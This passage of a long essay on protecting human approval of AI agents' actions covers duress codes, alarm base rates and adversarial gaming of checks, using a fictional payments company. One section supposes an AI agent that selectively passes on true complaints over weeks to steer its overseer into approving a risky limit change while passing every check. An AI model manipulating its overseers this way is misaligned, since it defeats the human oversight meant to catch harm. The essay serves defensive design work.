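The percentages themselves don't carry over to engineers reviewing requests. Participants in the experiment made three payments with a known chance of fraud, while an engineer may review thousands of requests and never knowingly see a malicious one. A payment also has only a few important details, such as the amount and the recipient, but a code change can do harm in ways that neither the engineer nor the checking software anticipates. There is also no register to check a code change's purpose against.

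Banks can also learn from customers who report their losses, but a company may never discover that a change it approved was harmful. The Payment Systems Regulator's *International Fraud Awareness Week* explains that since October 2024, the sending and receiving firms in the UK have split the cost of reimbursing victims, which gives them a financial reason to share intelligence and to stop or delay risky payments. A company that deploys an AI agent would have to create a similar incentive for the team that wants the agent's work approved quickly.

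A hold is easier to justify for a new refund limit, where waiting until morning does little harm, than for a repair during an outage, where delay could harm customers. If an engineer has seen the evidence and still insists on going ahead, whether the company may override them is partly a legal question.

### True information, selected over weeks

Suppose the agent never sends the 4:40 pm message. Instead, it gives the engineer a daily digest of customer complaints for six weeks. Fifty customers complain that refunds take too long, and the agent passes on 24 of their complaints. Another fifty report refunds that went to the wrong person, and it passes on one. Every complaint in the digests is real. The engineer gradually comes to think that the £500 limit does more harm than good.

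The agent then proposes raising the limit to £50,000 and describes the change accurately. The head of finance, who has read the same digests, confirms that he wants it. The reason given is true but incomplete, the message sets no deadline, and its tone is polite and neutral, so all four checks pass.

No single digest would look suspicious, because any useful summary leaves things out. The pattern appears only when someone compares everything the agent told the engineer with everything it could have told her. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark for information manipulation in conversations, gave its human checkers the full packet of evidence for each conversation, and cautions that their results do not measure how well people would do with only the conversation clip. A scanner that reads only the digests is similarly limited, because it can't see the complaints they omit.

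The company could keep a copy of all the complaints and periodically compare the two rates, 24 in 50 and one in 50. But it would have to think of sorting complaints this way, and an agent might have an honest reason for the difference, such as believing that another team handles misdirected refunds. Experiments offer little guidance on manipulation this slow. The malicious assistants in Pi and colleagues' simulations made at most two recommendations, and Shen and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after a single conversation. It would be more practical to have someone other than the agent choose a random sample of complaints for the engineer to read before she decides.

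## Can overseers safely signal that they are under duress?

The caller threatening the engineer's son phones her personal number, so the company has no record of the call. She may be the only person who could report him, and he may be listening when she tries. A duress code would let her send a warning while appearing to obey. Each time she pressed Approve, the gate would require a code, and she would type her normal code or, if coerced, her duress code.

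An overseer who does not know that someone is deceiving or manipulating her will not send a duress signal, and a bribed one will probably not want to.

### The user, the system and the coercer

*Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) analyses duress codes as an exchange between a user and a system in which a coercer tries to control what the user enters. At the payments company, the system is the approval software. Clark and Hengartner assume that the system is trustworthy and does not help the coercer.

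Besides normal and duress codes, the model includes invalid codes. These produce an error message, which the coercer can see.

When the system receives a duress code, it can react secretly, respond visibly, or do both. Neither the user nor the coercer can observe a secret reaction, such as a silent alarm. A visible response is shown on the screen, such as a message that the change is live or that the server is down. If the coercer can tell from the response which code the user typed, he can punish her for sending the signal.

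Clark and Hengartner make four assumptions about what the coercer can do:

- He knows how the scheme works, though not the codes themselves.
- He can watch the user type, or make her reveal a code and type it himself.
- He can make her log in repeatedly, using a different code each time.
- He can make her write down her codes and then pick one at random.

For an approval gate, it is realistic to assume that the coercer knows the duress signal scheme, because the company would have to explain it to every overseer, and any of them could tell someone else.

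### Why two codes can protect a building but not a payment

Some burglar alarms already use two codes. Suppose an intruder forces an employee to let him into an office, and he can't escape before the police arrive if they are called. Her normal code, 5839, turns the alarm off. Her duress code, 5893, appears to do the same but silently calls the police, so he needs her not to use it. Demanding a second, different code would only harm him, because one of the two would call the police.

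Suppose a man stands at the engineer's desk for ten minutes and demands that she approve the refund change. He needs the change to be live only briefly, because he can move the money before anyone reverses it. He makes her approve it twice, with a different code each time. She has only two codes, so one of the approvals is genuine. The alarm may still go off, but too late to stop him from moving the money.

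In some cases, an attacker coercing an overseer fails if the overseer enters the duress code even once, while in others the attacker succeeds if the overseer enters the normal code even once. A company considering a two-code scheme therefore has to know whether an alarm would arrive in time for someone to undo the harm.

Forced random choice is a threat even to the building. The intruder makes the employee write down both her normal code and her duress code, then tosses a coin to pick one, so he has a one-in-two chance of using the normal code. With three duress codes, his chance would fall to one in four, but she would have to remember four codes. Clark and Hengartner think a one-in-two risk of arrest would probably deter most intruders. That risk would be less likely to deter a caller in another country, because the police may never find him.

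A manager or partner who coerces the engineer for months could learn more from the same random choice between the two codes. If he picks one and nothing unusual happens over the following weeks, he can infer that it is probably the normal code and demand it every time.

### Locking the gate

Clark and Hengartner propose a lock to prevent a coercer from collecting both the user's normal code and her duress code. If she enters two different codes within a set period, the system locks her account for longer than the coercer can stay. Using the same code repeatedly does not lock it. The duress code alone must not trigger the lock, because the coercer could then threaten to hurt her if the account locks.

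Suppose the period is 15 minutes and the lock lasts an hour. The engineer enters her duress code, the man at her desk demands her other code, and the gate locks. He has to leave without knowing whether the first approval was genuine. If he had instead made her write down both codes and picked one at random, he would still have had a one-in-two chance of choosing the genuine one.

This scheme suits a cash machine better than a busy approval gate. If the engineer had approved a colleague's change five minutes before the man arrived, she would already have used her normal code within the period. Her duress code would then lock the gate at once, and if he knew about the earlier approval, he would know she had signalled duress. The company could reduce this risk by requiring a code only for rare, dangerous actions.

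The lock offers little protection against a partner or manager who is there for months and can demand one code on Monday and the other on Tuesday. He could also make the engineer lock herself out repeatedly, which at an approval gate could delay an urgent repair. The lock should therefore block only approvals, so that she can always refuse a request or stop the agent.

### Coercers who stay for months

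A persistent coercer can keep demanding new codes until the user runs out. Clark and Hengartner therefore looked for schemes with a practically unlimited supply of duress codes. In the simplest scheme, every code except the normal one signals duress, but then any typing error would send a silent alarm. A better scheme would also have many invalid codes, close enough to the valid ones that a mistake usually produces an error message. The rule for forming duress codes would have to be simple enough for a frightened person to apply.

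In Clark and Hengartner's 5-Dictionary scheme, the normal code is a set of five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words signal duress, and anything else is invalid. A dictionary of 25,000 words allows up to about 10²² combinations. If an engineer's code is "river candle lemon horse stamp", she can invent a duress code on the spot by replacing one word with another from the dictionary. Mistyping "horse" as "horsr" would produce an error, but mistyping it as "house" would send a false alarm. Clark and Hengartner expect the scheme to catch many typing errors but did not test it.

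Choosing a code at random no longer helps the coercer much. If he makes the engineer write down ten codes, she can write ten that signal duress, and he cannot check whether the normal code is among them. This protects her equally well whether the coercion lasts ten minutes or several months.

The visible response is harder to get right. Clark and Hengartner focused mainly on internet voting, where the server can show a vote as cast and then discard it, and the coercer never sees the individual vote. But the engineer's manager can look up the refund limit, and if it hasn't changed, he will suspect that she used a duress code. If the company lets the change go live to protect her, he gets what he wanted and the signal only alerts someone to the harm. Hiding the signal is easier when the coercer can't inspect the result, or has to leave before he can.

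Even if a system shows the coercer a convincing imitation of the new settings, he could still demand several codes and compare what each one produces. Clark and Hengartner conclude that the system would need an unlimited supply of plausible fakes, which is not always possible.

A persistent coercer may also know the normal code. A partner who has often watched the engineer type "river candle lemon horse stamp" at home will recognise any other phrase as a distress signal. He could also demand the information she would need to reset her code, which Clark and Hengartner describe as a back door. For serious risks, they see no alternative to setting and resetting codes in a controlled place where nobody can coerce the user.

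### When the coercer has help inside the company

A coercer may threaten several people at once. In *Duress Detection for Authentication Attacks Against Multiple Administrators*, Stefanov and Atallah (2010) considered a group in which some victims cooperate with the coercer and others secretly resist, and they required that the coercer be unable to tell which are which. At the payments company, he might force an administrator to show him the login records. If the records contained the engineer's distress signal, he would learn that she had resisted.

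*Duress Authentication via Partially Homomorphic Encryption*, a 2019 poster by Harsha and Atallah, explains the earlier scheme and proposes a new way to hide the signal. Each user has an ordinary password and an assigned keyword from a public list, such as names of birds. The user enters the assigned keyword for normal logins and any other keyword on the list to signal duress, so there is only one extra word to remember. The words on the list should differ by several letters so that a typing error rarely turns one into another.

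The poster's method of hiding the signal uses partially homomorphic encryption, which in this case lets software multiply numbers without decrypting them. For each user, the system stores an encrypted secret number r and the encrypted inverse of her keyword's number k. When she enters a keyword with the number k′, the system replaces r with

r × k′ ÷ k

Suppose r is 12 and the engineer's keyword is "heron", whose number is 3. If she enters "heron", the stored number remains 12 × 3 ÷ 3 = 12. If she enters "swan", whose number is 6, the stored number becomes 12 × 6 ÷ 3 = 24. The real calculation uses a different kind of arithmetic and much larger numbers. The encrypted version looks different after every login, so an administrator who reads the file can't tell whether the number itself has changed.

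Only a separate duress authority can decrypt the number and compare it with the original. Harsha and Atallah suggest giving this role to an outside body, such as the police or an alarm company. This is especially useful if the coercer is the engineer's manager, who might hear about an alarm sent to the company's own security team.

The scheme could also make it harder for a coercer to succeed by demanding a second code. If the engineer enters "swan" and then "heron", the stored number stays at 24. An approval gate that waited for the duress authority to check the number would hold both approvals. This wouldn't help if the coercer had already seen her use "heron" on an ordinary day. The AI agent must also have no access to what she types.

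### Would people use the code correctly?

People seem to see a need for duress codes. *The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) surveyed 281 people about where such codes would be useful. They named critical systems and institutions, because a successful attack there could have serious consequences, and personal accounts such as banking. An approval gate for a high-stakes AI action arguably belongs with the critical systems. But the survey measured perceptions, so it can't show whether anyone would remember a code or dare to use it during an attack.

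Evidence from real attacks is scarce. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) found that no cash machine had ever used an emergency PIN, despite a long-standing rumour that entering a PIN backwards would summon the police. Commission staff therefore could not reach a definitive conclusion about whether emergency PINs would work.

Bank of America objected to having customers signal duress by entering their PINs in reverse, because its customers' PINs could have up to 12 digits and a frightened person would struggle to reverse them. Some PINs, such as 2222 and 4334, are the same in both directions. An Illinois banking regulator argued that severe stress can make even a normal PIN difficult to remember.

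Banks also worried that customers would hesitate or make mistakes, and that a robber might take this for stalling and hurt them. Wells Fargo considered it safest for a customer to comply. The FTC staff found no evidence either way on whether emergency PINs would increase injuries. Police often couldn't have reached a victim in time. According to the FTC, they responded to about 26 per cent of reported robberies within five minutes. The engineer would have to weigh a similar risk to her son, and she has little reason to take that risk unless she trusts the company to act quickly and discreetly.

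People can also send a duress signal by accident. The FTC quotes a warning that people with home alarms easily confuse their duress code with their normal one. They think they have only turned the alarm off and don't know that armed police may be on the way.

Wells Fargo tested visible alarm buttons on several cash machines in Oakland, California, in the early 1990s. In less than six months, the buttons produced 500 alarms, none of them genuine, and the police asked the bank to remove them. This is weak evidence about secret codes, because anyone walking past could press a button. The manufacturer later made the button work only after a customer inserted a card, and claimed that this greatly reduced false alarms.

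An experiment on voting gives a better indication of how often people would confuse two codes. For *E-Vote Your Conscience*, Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 people in a Boston-area park to vote in a mock online election. In a real election, each voter would register in a private booth and receive a real voting credential. They could also create fake ones that look the same but cast votes that don't count. A voter could give a fake credential to a coercer or use it in front of him. Only the voter's own marks on the envelopes distinguish the real credential from the fakes.

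Of the 120 participants who learned about fake credentials, 96 per cent understood what they were for, and 53 per cent said they would create one in a real election. But 10 per cent mistakenly voted with a fake credential when asked to use the real one. If overseers made this mistake as often, one in ten would raise a false alarm when approving something freely.

Merino and colleagues did not coerce anyone, and participants voted soon after creating their credentials, so the study could not measure errors under stress or after months without practice. Overseers might do better with training and frequent use of their normal code. But they would rarely or never need the duress code, so they could still forget it.

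The people most likely to need the system seemed to trust it. Merino and colleagues found that 22 per cent of participants had experienced coercion or vote buying, or knew directly of a case. This group rated online voting with fake credentials about as trustworthy as voting in person on paper.

### Signals that London ignored

Captured radio operators in the Second World War used a kind of duress code. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British organisation that sent agents into occupied Europe, taught its operators to include deliberate errors, called security checks, in their messages. If the Germans captured an operator and made him transmit, he could leave the errors out to signal that he was under duress.

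Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator for SOE, signalled that he was under duress while transmitting for his German captors in March 1942. Time's *Operation North Pole*, a review of a book by the German officer Hermann Giskes, describes the captors standing ready to jam the signal at the first misplaced dot or dash. By his own account, Lauwers had instructions to garble every sixteenth letter. He warned SOE by sending the Germans' text without those errors, which looked to his captors like obedience.

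SOE accepted the message as genuine and later ignored even the letters "CAU" and "GHT", which Lauwers added at the beginning and end of messages. It kept sending agents and weapons, often directly to the Germans. The Germans captured 54 agents, 50 of whom died.

Omitting a security check also worked as a duress signal for MI6, another British service. Its operator Willem van der Reyden left out his check after the Germans captured him, and MI6 then broke off contact, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*. According to a note in a CIA file, the German accounts of his case differ. One officer wrote that an attempt to get an answer from London failed, while Giskes mentioned only hearing of the arrest.

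A missing security check is ambiguous, because a tired or hurried operator might forget it. This ambiguity hid the warning from the Germans, but it could also have made the warning easier for London to dismiss. It doesn't explain why SOE overlooked the letters that spelled "caught". The economist van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would call the failure tunnel vision, a reluctance to consider alternatives to a preferred line of thought. He adds that SOE's Dutch section was not the only one to miss signs that the Germans controlled its radios.

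The Germans eventually replaced the captured operators with their own. A review in The Spectator (1953) argues that the operation could therefore have succeeded even if Lauwers had refused to transmit. Similarly, an attacker who can get past the approval gate without the engineer doesn't need to coerce her, so she has no chance to signal.

At the payments company, a team under pressure to release the refund change might dismiss a duress code as a typing error. The company could test this by having overseers enter duress codes in unannounced drills and recording how often anyone responds.

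## How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose a check flags the engineer's approval of the refund change. The security officer who receives the alarm wants to know how likely it is that someone coerced the engineer. That depends on the check's sensitivity, its false-alarm rate, and the base rate, which is the share of all approvals that are coerced. If coercion is rare, most alarms will be false even if the check makes few mistakes.

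### From error rates to the share of correct alarms

Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false-alarm rate f. The check correctly flags a share b × s of all approvals and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × f. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

(b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

In an invented example, the payments company handles 10,000 approvals a year, of which 5 are coerced. A stress sensor catches 90 per cent of coerced approvals and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. On average, it would flag 4.5 of the 5 coerced approvals and about 1,000 of the 9,995 others, so about one in 223 of its alarms would be right.

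Expecting 90 per cent of the alarms to be right would be committing the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects computer intruders, and the same is true of the stress sensor. Catching all five coerced approvals would raise the share of correct alarms only from 0.45 to 0.5 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would raise it to 4.3 per cent. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.045 per cent, which means four or five false alarms a year.

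The next table applies error rates from real studies to the same 10,000 approvals. None of the studies involved people approving AI actions. The skin conductance rates come from the staged confrontation over a laptop password, the questionnaire rates from women in doctors' waiting rooms, and the wristband rates from nurses on hospital shifts.

| Check | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share that are right |
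|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance, Gupta and colleagues | 96.9% | 1.7% | 4.8 | 170 | 2.8% |
| Four questions about abuse, Sohal and colleagues | 81% | 5% | 4.1 | 500 | 0.8% |
| Wristband stress detector, Kwon and colleagues | 58.3% | 53.5% | 2.9 | 5,347 | 0.05% |

The wristband's 0.05 per cent is almost the same as the base rate, so its alarms would give the security officer practically no information.

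Even the 2.8 per cent for skin conductance is probably too high, because Gupta and colleagues calculated their error rates for ten-second recordings, and a five-minute review contains 30. If each recording had an independent 1.7 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, 40 per cent of free reviews would have at least one false alarm. The real share would probably be lower, because successive recordings of the same person tend to be similar. The company could also require several alarms in a row, but would then have to measure the error rates for that rule.

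### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council published a similar calculation for polygraph screening. The calculation assumed 10,000 government employees, including ten spies, and a test more accurate than the Council expected any polygraph to be in practice. The table shows the results for a threshold that catches most spies and one that limits false alarms.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies | Spies who pass |
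|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Limits false alarms | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 8 |

The threshold that limits false alarms classifies more than 99.5 per cent of the employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

Passing this version of the test also lowers the chance that someone is a spy only slightly, from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245. Yet the National Research Council found that security officials widely believed that passing clears a person of suspicion. It judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, could probably have taken such a test three times without being caught before he did considerable damage. The payments company would make the same mistake if it treated the lack of an alarm as proof that an approval was given freely and relaxed its other precautions.

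The test would be much more useful on criminal suspects. If half the suspects were guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. If one approval in ten were coerced, 86 per cent of the skin conductance alarms would be right. A company could therefore reserve an unreliable check for approvals that already look suspicious, such as those that follow an unexplained refusal.

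Duress alarms in Perth, Australia, also became less reliable when there was less crime to detect. *An analysis of the monitored electronic alarm activations* (Bloom, Cross and McDougall, 1991) studied alarms that police attended in May and September 1989. In banks and other financial premises, the share of duress alarms that were genuine fell from 8.3 to 1.5 per cent as robberies fell from seven to one. If each robbery set off one alarm, there were about 77 false alarms in May and 66 in September, so false alarms fell by a much smaller proportion than robberies.

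In shops and other commercial premises, about 12 per cent of duress alarms were genuine in both months. User error caused 35 per cent of all duress alarms in September. But 69 per cent of those reported by the public were genuine, which Bloom and colleagues attribute to people reporting robberies in progress.

### Combining two checks

A company can also require two checks to agree. Suppose it has software that compares each review with the engineer's past reviews, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If this software examines only the approvals that the stress sensor has flagged, it will also flag 3.6 of the 4.5 coerced ones and 10 of the 1,000 free ones. About 26 per cent of the remaining alarms will be right, but the company will miss 1.4 coerced approvals a year instead of 0.5.

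The National Research Council calls this serial testing. If the checks are independent, their sensitivities multiply to give a combined sensitivity of 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8), and their false-alarm rates multiply to give a combined rate of 0.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.01). In parallel testing, an alarm from either check is enough. A coerced approval then goes undetected only if both checks miss it, which happens in 2 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.2), but the false-alarm rate rises to 10.9 per cent.

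| Rule for raising an alarm | Coerced approvals caught | Coerced approvals missed | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress sensor alone | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.45% |
| Either check | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1,089 | 0.45% |
| Both checks, independent | 3.6 | 1.4 | 10 | 26% |
| Both checks, false alarms fully overlapping | 3.6 | 1.4 | 100 | 3.5% |

The last row shows what could happen if the same stressful decisions set off both checks. During an outage, an engineer may sweat and hurry through her review, so the sensor and the software may both flag an approval that she gives freely. Used alone, the software would wrongly flag about 100 free approvals a year. If the sensor also flags all 100, requiring both checks to agree removes none of these false alarms. The company would then do better to drop the sensor, since the software alone would catch four coerced approvals with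 the same number of false alarms. If the sensor flagged only half of the 100, 50 false alarms would remain and about 7 per cent of the alarms would be right.

It is therefore better to combine checks that fail for different reasons. An outage can make the engineer both sweat and hurry, but it doesn't change whether the head of finance asked for a higher refund limit. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to think that a well-designed series of tests would detect deception better than a single test, but found no serious studies of the idea.

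### When an unreliable alarm is worth acting on

If q is the probability that a flagged approval is coerced, M is the harm from letting a coerced approval through and F is the cost of responding to a false alarm, responding is worthwhile if

q × M > (1 − q) × F

This simple version assumes that the response always prevents the harm and has no downside when the alarm is right. As a ratio, the rule is that the harm from a missed case must be more than (1 − q) ÷ q times the harm from a false alarm, where (1 − q) ÷ q is the number of false alarms for each correct one. For the stress sensor, that number is about 222.

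Suppose each alarm leads to a short delay and a private phone call, which cost £50, and each missed case costs £500,000. The sensor's false alarms would cost about £50,000 a year, and responding to its correct ones would prevent £2.25 million of harm. If every alarm instead led to a suspension and an investigation, a false alarm might cost £5,000. The false alarms would then cost about £5 million a year, more than the harm prevented.

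If a missed case would be catastrophic, the company might do better to hold every approval. About one in 18,000 of the approvals that the sensor doesn't flag is coerced, so holding these too is worthwhile if a missed case costs more than 18,000 times as much as a false alarm. The sensor is therefore useful only when the ratio of these costs is between about 222 and 18,000. If a false alarm costs £50 and a missed case costs £500,000, the ratio is 10,000, which is within this range.

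These inputs are guesses, so the company should check whether different guesses would change its decision. The National Research Council calls this sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to a check's sensitivity. If one approval in 20,000 is coerced, the useful range becomes about 2,200 to 180,000, so the company should still respond to the sensor's alarms. If one in 200 is coerced, the range is about 22 to 1,800, and the company should hold every approval.

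The response may also fail, for example because the engineer is too frightened to tell the truth on the phone. If it prevents the harm only half the time, both ends of the range double. A check that successfully deters attackers also lowers the base rate, which makes a larger share of its alarms false.

The National Research Council similarly recommends a low threshold when false alarms do little harm. It would let a failed polygraph test trigger an investigation but not justify action against an employee. But it advises against basing a decision about polygraph screening on a full numerical comparison of drawbacks and benefits, because many of the inputs are too uncertain and people disagree about how to weigh staff morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy.

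Police face a similar trade-off with burglar alarms. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, between 94 and 98 per cent of alarm calls to American police are false. One remedy is to make alarm companies verify a crime before they call the police, but the center says this works best if duress alarms are exempt. This is probably because delay does more harm when someone may be in danger.

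The stress sensor would produce about four alarms every working day, and staff might eventually ignore them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma in computer security, where responding to every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set a waiting time before anyone acts on an alarm. At an approval gate, waiting would be safe only if the change stayed on hold.

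### Why the error rates and base rate are so uncertain

Even for ordinary crime, the base rate of coercion can be impossible to find. When FTC staff studied emergency PINs for cash machines, they found no organisation that systematically recorded how often robbers forced customers to withdraw money. The FBI's bank crime statistics left out robberies of customers at cash machines because these are not federal offences. The Los Angeles police had a box for such robberies on their report form, but a tick didn't show whether the robber forced the withdrawal or struck afterwards, so someone would have had to read each report to find out.

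Payments made through deception are easier to count because many victims report them. In 2023, 33 of every million payments that Santander received were authorised push payment scams, compared with 122 at Metro Bank, according to the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. Coercion at an approval gate could be rarer or more common than these scams. If it were as common as they were at Metro Bank, which is about a quarter of the invented base rate of 500 per million, only 0.11 per cent of the stress sensor's alarms would be right.

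A company can't work out its base rate by counting alarms. The number of false alarms from the stress sensor would typically vary by about 30 from year to year by chance, which would hide the four or five correct ones. Finding no cases also proves little. If the company would notice only one coerced approval in ten, finding none among 10,000 approvals would still be statistically compatible with nearly 30 having been coerced.

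Sensitivity is hard to measure because simulated coercion has to be mild. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some participants weren't nervous throughout the confrontation, and acknowledge that the staged events varied between participants. Real cases involve real fear, but often nobody has an independent record of what happened.

The National Research Council warns that studies of real polygraph tests include cases in which the test itself affected the outcome. Suppose a sensor flags two of five coerced engineers, and both admit in a follow-up interview that someone threatened them. Nobody interviews the other three. The company's records contain only two confirmed cases, both flagged by the sensor, so its sensitivity appears to be 100 per cent when it is really 40 per cent.

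Software that learns to recognise coercion from many measurements would need many confirmed cases. Medical studies of this kind usually have at least several hundred people in each diagnostic group, according to the National Research Council. At five coerced approvals a year, the company would need 60 years to collect 300, even if it discovered every one. It would also need new cases to test the software.

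The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure. Since nearly all approvals are presumably given freely, the share of ordinary approvals that a check flags is a close estimate. The company could measure this share by running the check for several months before relying on it, including during outages, deadlines and night shifts.

### What unannounced drills could measure

The company can use drills to measure how well its context checks detect deception, because it knows which requests in a drill are deceptive. It could plant 50 requests with forged test reports and block the changes from going live. If the checks flagged 45 of them, their estimated sensitivity would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 78 to 97 per cent. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of forgery the company had thought of.

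The company could run duress code drills by secretly telling randomly chosen engineers to use their codes at the next approval, then measuring how many remembered them and how long the response team took to act. LMPD's *Appropriate Use of Duress Hold up and Panic Alarms*, guidance from the police in Louisville, Kentucky, recommends special training and frequent drills to prevent false activations. The company could check whether drills have this effect by counting accidental duress signals before and after a period of drills.

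The response team should not know when to expect a drill, or it may perform better than on an ordinary day. For similar reasons, the National Research Council thinks polygraph tests at unexpected times would probably work better than tests on a known schedule.

Frequent drills could also keep the response team from assuming that every alarm is a mistake. With two independent checks, the team would receive about 14 alarms a year, and adding 50 drills would greatly increase the share of alarms that require a full response. But the team might then dismiss a real alarm as a drill, so it would have to treat every alarm as real until it had reached the engineer.

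Drills can't measure how well a skin sensor detects coercion, because an engineer following the company's instructions has no reason to fear for her son. They also can't show whether she would dare to use the duress code with the caller listening.

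## How could an adversary game the checks?

Most of the error rates above come from studies in which nobody tried to beat the check. An adversary who knows how the payments company protects its approvals could try to avoid setting off alarms, set them off on purpose, or steal the records that the checks produce. A dishonest engineer could also falsely claim that someone coerced her.

### Avoiding an alarm

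The simplest way to avoid an alarm is to choose an attack that the company isn't checking for. If engineers wear stress sensors, an attacker has a reason to bribe one, or to slant what she reads for six weeks, instead of threatening her. Deception may also work better than threats, since it won far more approvals than coercion did in the experiments on AI reviewers. A fall in coercion alarms could therefore mean that attackers have changed their methods rather than given up. The company can also look for unexplained money, undisclosed interests and selective information, but slow manipulation would remain hard to detect.

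An attacker with more time could make pressure part of the engineer's baseline. If a manager frightened the engineer for months before she enrolled in Gupta and Gao's system, the system would learn her frightened state as normal. It might then accept her under threat and reject her when she was calm.

Software that monitors working habits has a similar weakness if it keeps updating its baseline. Suppose it flags any review that takes less than half the engineer's average time over the previous month. If constant pressure shortens her reviews by 5 per cent a week, a ten-minute review will take less than four minutes after 20 weeks, and the software will never flag one.

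Comparing her with a fixed earlier period, or with colleagues who do similar work, would expose the change. But a fixed baseline goes out of date when her work changes, and the same manager may also be pressuring her colleagues.

### Altering the signal

A coerced engineer might also try to look calm, because the caller orders her to or because she thinks an alarm would get her son hurt. The closest evidence comes from research on polygraph countermeasures, the tricks people use to pass the test.

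Honts et al. (1994), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, tested 120 people, 100 of whom were guilty. They trained 80 of the guilty participants in either a physical or a mental countermeasure. About half of those trained in each type beat the test, and the countermeasures were difficult to detect with instruments or by watching. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, an experiment with 40 people, found that both types also reduced the accuracy of a test for hidden knowledge, and that the physical type reduced it more.

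The National Research Council describes other studies in which mental countermeasures had weak effects or none. In one small experiment, a tranquilliser made deception harder to detect, but a later experiment with the same dose found no effect. The council notes that all the countermeasure studies used mock crimes and that most of the evidence for large effects came from Honts and his colleagues. It knew of no published research on highly motivated people with extensive training. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) concludes that the quality of polygraph research had changed little since the council's report.

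How well countermeasures work also depends on what the test measures. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes two studies of a test that looks for reactions to details only a guilty person would recognise. In those studies, mental countermeasures made skin conductance less useful but did not affect a measure of breathing. *Evidence of memory from brain data* reports that training reduced the share of guilty people detected by a brain-wave test from over 90 per cent to just over 80 per cent. Using several sensors could therefore make a check harder to beat, although an outage might trigger them all at once.

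These figures don't measure how often a coerced engineer could beat a stress sensor. Polygraph examiners usually compare a person's reactions to different questions, and the best-studied countermeasures strengthen reactions to the harmless ones. The engineer would have to do the opposite and reduce her reaction to a real threat. The National Research Council reports a widespread belief that this doesn't work on a polygraph, but found no studies that had tested it. Gupta and Gao mention that an attacker might sedate the user, but they didn't test this either.

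An attacker might instead combine the frightened user's voice with a calm person's skin reading. To prevent this, Gupta and Gao suggest a device that reads fingerprints and skin conductance at the same time, which would link the reading to the right person. They did not build one, and it would not protect against a user who had learned to control her reaction.

An attempt to look calm is not reliable evidence of coercion. Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, found that 60 per cent of guilty participants tried countermeasures without being told to. Innocent people use them too, and the National Research Council cites evidence that this can make them look more deceptive. Few approvals are coerced, so most engineers who tried to calm themselves before a review would just be nervous.

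### Causing alarms

An attacker can stop a change without the engineer's cooperation by setting off an alarm. Suppose a colleague has been stealing through a fault in the refund software, and the engineer is about to approve the repair. If he frightens her just before the review, her skin conductance may rise enough for the gate to hold the repair, even though the repair is sound.

If the company reassigns people whose approvals often set off alarms, an attacker could also use repeated alarms to remove the careful engineer who is most likely to refuse him. The National Research Council warns that, even without an attacker, security agencies can lose skilled employees because of false alarms in polygraph screening, either because those employees fall under suspicion or because they leave to avoid it.

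An attacker could also cause false alarms so that staff learn to ignore them. In the earlier example with two independent checks, the company received about 14 alarms a year, and about a quarter of them were correct. One extra false alarm a week would reduce that share to about 5 per cent. When the attacker then threatened someone, the response team might assume the alarm was false.

The company can limit the damage by never counting an unconfirmed alarm against an engineer. It can also investigate the cause of each false alarm and look for patterns, such as several alarms about the same repair or several that follow calls from the same number. These steps would make it harder to discredit her, but the attacker may want only a delay, and investigating takes time.

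### Exploiting the records

A stress sensor produces a record of each overseer's reactions, which could help an attacker choose a victim. The records might show which overseers react most strongly to pressure, when they are most strained, and whose messages upset them.

An adversary who stole the file might also use it to choose an engineer to threaten whose fear the sensor would likely miss, or to find one who could easily be discredited with false alarms. The National Research Council describes two studies published in 1980 that compared people by how often their skin conductance changed without an obvious cause. People with few such changes were less likely to be caught hiding information, and innocent people with frequent changes were more often wrongly judged deceptive. A later study found no link between these changes and detection, so the pattern may not be reliable.

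Gupta and Gao considered whether stolen records could also help an attacker work out a calm user's key. They assumed the attacker had the frightened user's readings, the software's tables and a database showing how stress changes other people's readings. The attacker could then use patterns in the database to rule out some keys.

The part of the key based on skin conductance has 50 bits. In the worst case, the patterns reduced its effective length by roughly 20 per cent, to about 40 bits. Gupta and Gao call this reduction small, but it cuts the number of combinations an attacker has to try by a factor of about a thousand.

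The formula implies a much more serious weakness. Because every feature is a multiple of the same average and compared with the same threshold, the 50 bits can form at most 51 combinations for a given set of multipliers.

Wolotsky and colleagues worry that an attacker could steal a user's normal bodily signals, for instance while she sleeps. Their login instead uses her reaction to registered music, which should occur only while the music plays. But it often accepted the right person when the wrong music was playing, so signals recorded on another occasion might also get an attacker in.

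The best defence is to keep as little data as possible. The sensor could process the readings itself, delete them after each approval and report only whether it raised an alarm. It would still need to keep a baseline, and deleting the readings would make it harder to measure the sensor's error rates or investigate a later claim of coercion.

### Claiming coercion falsely

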